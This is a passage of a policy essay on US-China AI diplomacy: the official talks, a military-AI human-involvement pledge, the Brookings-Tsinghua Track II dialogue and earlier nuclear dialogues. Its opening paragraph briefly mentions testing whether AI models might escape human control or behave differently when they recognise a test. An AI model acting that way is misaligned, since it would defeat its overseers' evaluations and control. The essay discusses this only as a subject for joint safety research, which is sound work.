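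At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, suggested technical exchanges. American and Chinese researchers could compare how they test whether a model might escape human control, or how they test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. Each side could use what it learned without waiting for a binding agreement on limits. Sheehan also wanted the November meeting to establish a structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible.

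Political support for the talks is uneven. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting, he told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said in late September it was willing to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue, but insisted that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

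### A broader promise on military AI

The Shenzhen meeting may also have extended the Lima statement. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On its face, this extends well beyond nuclear weapons to conventional strikes and perhaps intelligence.

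The scope of the understanding depends on which of Bessent's statements one uses. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a human to take part when an AI system picks a target for a single drone, while the second might restrict only the order to start a campaign. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no pledge on military decisions, so the agreement currently rests on the American description of it.

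Even the broadest version might not prevent the kind of accident that worries people most. According to Huxiu, CNN reported in September that an American military intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces gathered to board the ship. A senior analyst then reread the report and said it was completely wrong, and the military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the incident.

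Huxiu suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel, because the New York talks took place two days after CNN's report. The timing is weak evidence, since neither government has made that connection and Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold AI talks. The episode is more useful as a test of the two promises. The Lima statement wouldn't apply, because nobody was deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's broader rule would apply, but the Americans would have satisfied it, since people requested the report, believed it and prepared the raid. A person also stopped the raid, which shows why human involvement matters, but they did so by checking the machine's work, which a promise of human involvement does not require.

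### The Asia Society's part

The Asia Society has had a small documented part in unofficial discussion of these questions. It sent participants to the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026, between the May and September summits. The series began in 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), citing the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the dialogue brought together Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks with American participants. Delegates planned to discuss political trust, trade, and possible collaboration in AI and other technologies.

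MLex published its summary on the day of the meeting, and it lists an agenda rather than results. It does not name the organiser or any delegates, so the Asia Society's presence is not evidence that it ran the dialogue or that Daniels attended. The agenda was also built around collaboration in AI rather than avoiding war, so delegates could have spent a productive day on medical research or energy use without mentioning early warning.

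The other documented occasion was an Asia Society event in San Francisco on 9 July 2026, where former American officials discussed the coming government talks. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that Washington should keep talking for its own security. Chow reported her as saying that talks give Americans "visibility into where China is going", including what China gets right and wrong. She warned that a country that cuts itself off can no longer understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

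This argument may persuade an American who thinks dialogue is a favour to Beijing, but it could also put off the Chinese officials whose candour the talks depend on. They have no reason to describe a weakness to someone who hopes to exploit it. The S&ED's air-traffic negotiators used what they learned in a more reciprocal way.

No public statement by Daniels on AI risk, the Lima statement or the official AI talks has come to light.

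## What Track II dialogue can and cannot do

Daniels has worked in Track II diplomacy for more than a decade, but no general statement from her about its purpose or limits has been found. Her main recommendation from the 2020 Taiwan talks suggests a modest view of what such dialogue can achieve, since only the authorities in Beijing and Taipei could set up the kind of signalling she wanted.

Her former employer, NCAFP, makes a larger claim in *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, where it says the aim is to resolve problems that governments are "unwilling or unable to address in official dialogue". In a report on US-China relations, NCAFP (2023) put more weight on "exploration and learning", which means finding out what the other side wants and why, and participants can learn a great deal about this even if the meeting doesn't resolve any problems.

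Supporters of Track II also say it lets people test ideas before governments take positions, maintains contact when official talks stop, and informs officials of what participants learn. The public record of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security is full enough to check these claims.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019, where Brookings staff proposed it to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The first round took place that October. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds, which covered such questions as which targets and data should be off limits for AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. Two foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, paid for the meetings. The teams had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June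 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

Participants described their methods at a 2025 Brookings Institution webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most valuable memos explained how AI systems fail. Suppose an American planner believes the Chinese don't realise that a targeting system can mistake a bus for a missile launcher. He may expect them to deploy such a system quickly, and skip his own safety tests to keep up. A Chinese memo describing that error would remove his reason for skipping the tests, though it wouldn't prove that the Chinese military had fixed the problem.

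The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, began with short hypothetical cases and later put Americans and Chinese on the same team. She wrote the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident, so nobody had to defend their own country. Each side also proposed scenarios, which showed what it feared most.

The main published product is a pair of glossaries. Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American experts' definitions, and the Chinese experts compiled their own. The teams discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, comparing definitions that their governments had already published, but did not try to write common ones. This comparison can show officials that they mean different things by a term such as "human control" before they agree to it, but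 they would still have to settle the difference themselves.

An American participant in a Track II meeting on AI in Thailand in May 2024 described a good example of testing an idea. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), which does not name the organiser, the Chinese participants in that series of meetings had preferred to discuss broad principles. The group then played out a case in which a weapon's algorithm went wrong and killed another country's pilot. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident. They went on to discuss standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents, including how one country could trust the other to keep a faulty system out of service until it was fixed.

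### Whether it shaped the official talks

Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, told the webinar that the two teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. He was proud that Biden and Xi had then endorsed this principle in Lima. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* confirms that the teams agreed first, since it records their agreement and was published in April 2024, seven months before the Lima statement.

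But the Pentagon had adopted a similar and broader rule in 2022, while Kahl ran policy there. On the American side, the idea may have come into the dialogue from the government. Beijing's agreement is harder to explain, and no Chinese official has credited the dialogue on the record.

The participant who spoke to DefenseScoop said that AI probably would not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit without Track II. In the participant's account, the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, but ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and by the summit most governments had their own reasons to discuss AI.

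There is better evidence that ideas from the dialogue reached American officials than that they reached Chinese ones. The American team met Pentagon staff before going to Thailand and planned to brief them afterwards, and the participant described former officials talking to old colleagues "over a beer". The participant could only hope that the same happened on the Chinese side.

The Geneva talks of May 2024 count against the stronger claims about Track II's influence. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic" in a Brookings podcast and said the two governments had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The unofficial teams had been meeting for more than four years by then, and Brookings had published suggested topics only weeks before. Officials, not the dialogue's participants, were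 responsible for preparing the meeting, but whatever understanding the participants had passed on was not enough to get the two delegations to agree on what to discuss. The public record suggests that the dialogue probably had some influence on Washington, but doesn't show that it determined what either government said.

### What fifteen years of nuclear talks produced

Unofficial talks on nuclear weapons have a longer record. American and Chinese experts met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, according to *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020). A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on the series, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Officials and military officers attended these Track 1.5 talks in a private capacity, so the talks had a more direct route into government than the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue did.

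Santoro and Gromoll (2020) recall in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogues at first arrived with scripted talking points, and that it took three to five years to build enough trust for freer discussion. Even basic words caused misunderstandings. "Deterrence" suggested blackmail to Chinese participants, so they looked alarmed when an American said that Washington wanted to strengthen it.

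Patience gave the Americans knowledge they could hardly have got elsewhere. In 2008 they learned that Beijing was reviewing its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese participants began to contradict one another in front of them. Officers from China's nuclear missile force at first stayed away, then sat silently along the wall, and eventually presented papers. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, wrote in Roberts's collection that the Americans stopped disputing that the no-first-use policy was genuine, though they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances.

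Better understanding did not always make either country safer. The Americans told the Chinese that they were worried about China's practice of basing nuclear and conventional missiles together. An American strike on the conventional missiles could destroy nuclear ones by mistake and look like the start of a nuclear war. The Chinese understood the concern but saw an advantage in keeping the Americans worried. They replied that the worry made them more confident in the practice.

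The talks also failed at one of their main aims, starting official ones. Chinese experts apparently agreed unanimously that Beijing should accept Washington's invitation, but the Communist Party rejected their advice. Chinese participants later argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The Americans had warned for years that they would not accept unofficial talks as a substitute, and they eventually stopped funding them. In this case, unofficial dialogue may have made it easier for Beijing to avoid official talks. Washington was not much more receptive, and Roberts concedes that American policy did not adapt to what participants had learned.

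The talks also failed to maintain contact when relations were at their worst. China postponed the 2018 meeting in Beijing after the United States imposed sanctions on part of China's military. Senior Chinese participants stopped coming, and some of those who did travel were harassed at American airports. The series formally ended in March 2020, a few months before China began to fear an American attack.

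Other channels lasted. Daniels's Taiwan group met that October, and the Brookings-Tsinghua teams moved online during the pandemic. Another Track II security dialogue held its fifteenth yearly round in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*. Private funding probably helped the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, since no government agency could end it by cutting a budget. Even so, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has been involved from the start, said new sanctions made the meetings more difficult.

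Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, concluded that nobody could judge the talks' "real" impact while there were no official negotiations to compare them with. He also faulted participants for explaining their governments' positions at length while doing little to bring those positions closer together. Santoro helped organise the talks, as did Roberts, briefly. Both judged the talks worthwhile, as one would expect of organisers, so their list of failures is more credible.

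### Proposals that governments ignore

In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command and control. A government that finds an intruder in these networks may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Track II participants called on both governments to address this danger, but Jiang (2025) writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that their points "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes".

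Experts have continued to discuss the idea. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint essay by members of both Brookings-Tsinghua teams, Kahl suggested adding to the Lima statement a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Neither government has announced such a pledge.

R. David Edelman, another former White House official in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, disagrees with critics who see this as failure. He told the Brookings podcast that governments should be free to walk away from unofficial ideas, because this deniability makes it safe to explore them. He said officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies", so outsiders can do that work and officials can take what they want from it. Hass added that progress is "jagged", with several fruitless meetings followed by a sudden advance.

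Both points are fair, but supporters could use them to dismiss any evidence against Track II, by counting every adopted proposal as a success and every ignored one as an idea that officials may still use later. A fairer test is what officials do once they need such a proposal. They need one now for the planned AI incident channel. In his part of the joint essay, Kahl suggests a shared classification of AI failures and standard procedures for contacting the other side when a military AI system does something unintended. If the two governments adopt something similar, and officials say where they got it, the case for Track II will be much stronger.

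### Who takes part

Some critics think Chinese participants can only repeat official positions. The nuclear talks give mixed evidence. The Chinese participants spoke more freely for several years, but by the end they were making the same arguments about arms control that Chinese experts had made in the 1990s.

The 2025 webinar was mixed as well. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area). Xiao pointed out that some Chinese scientists strongly disagreed with Lu. But Chinese scholars can disagree about a scientific forecast like this at little risk. When a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, nobody answered until Schneider said that no one there could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published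 policies on the subject and that the Americans were still waiting for similar documents from China.

Participants who stick to the official line can still be informative. Santoro and Gromoll found that after years of hearing the same people, they could tell when a complaint had become more serious, as with American missile defences in Japan and South Korea. That helps with understanding Beijing's position but much less with testing a new idea, because participants who aren't free to support the idea can't say whether Beijing might accept it.

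A shortage of experts also limits Track II dialogue. Roberts had trouble finding Americans who had thought about cyber and space weapons in relation to China, and said the American pool of nuclear experts had not grown in 15 years, while China's had. AI makes the shortage worse because a useful participant has to understand the technology, military operations and the other country. Xiao said that more than 20 Chinese experts contributed to the Brookings-Tsinghua project, though not all could attend every meeting. Even good experts may be guessing about the systems that matter, and Jiang warned that academics know little about how far militaries have put AI to use.

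### What might leak

Talks between rivals can also give away secrets. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ran technical exchanges, which Washington halted in 1998 amid allegations of Chinese spying. Chinese participants in the later nuclear talks cited the episode as proof that cooperation among specialists can backfire when leaders don't trust each other.

The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The official said this was acceptable because the Americans wanted to get information across, and a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster. That reasoning applies to messages the Americans have prepared, but not to information an engineer accidentally reveals over dinner.

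Santoro and Gromoll answered a similar worry about the nuclear talks by noting that, although the Americans disclosed more than the Chinese, most of it was already public, and what the Chinese shared was rarer. This defence is weaker for AI, where much of the valuable knowledge belongs to companies or secret military programmes. Kahl acknowledged that the openness needed to build confidence could expose weaknesses and raise fears of espionage. He proposed that the two countries exchange testing principles and descriptions of procedures, but not code. For instance, an American could explain that the military tests its targeting systems in fog, without saying which system failed.

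### What the 2021 audit can support

Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge what Track II dialogue can do. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams published nothing about their work for the first few years, which Meserole thought helped them build trust. Some reports of the nuclear talks remain unpublished. The Pentagon agency that paid for those talks also paid for Santoro and Gromoll's review of them.

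Daniels's audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) doesn't show what Track II can achieve, because it tracked published official promises and Track II produces none. The successes she described also depended on official authority. Unofficial experts might have proposed an email link for satellite collisions, for example, but they could not have ordered anyone to use it.

The audit could support Track II indirectly, if unofficial talks lead to official ones and official ones then produce results. Daniels's evidence concerns only the second step. The nuclear series is a discouraging precedent for the first step, and the AI dialogue is a more hopeful but uncertain one.

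Her method would still be worth borrowing. Organisers could keep a dated list of every proposal and the officials they briefed on it, then publish the list after a few years without naming who said what. Researchers could then ask officials where they first came across an idea that later became policy. They would need to ask both Chinese and American officials.
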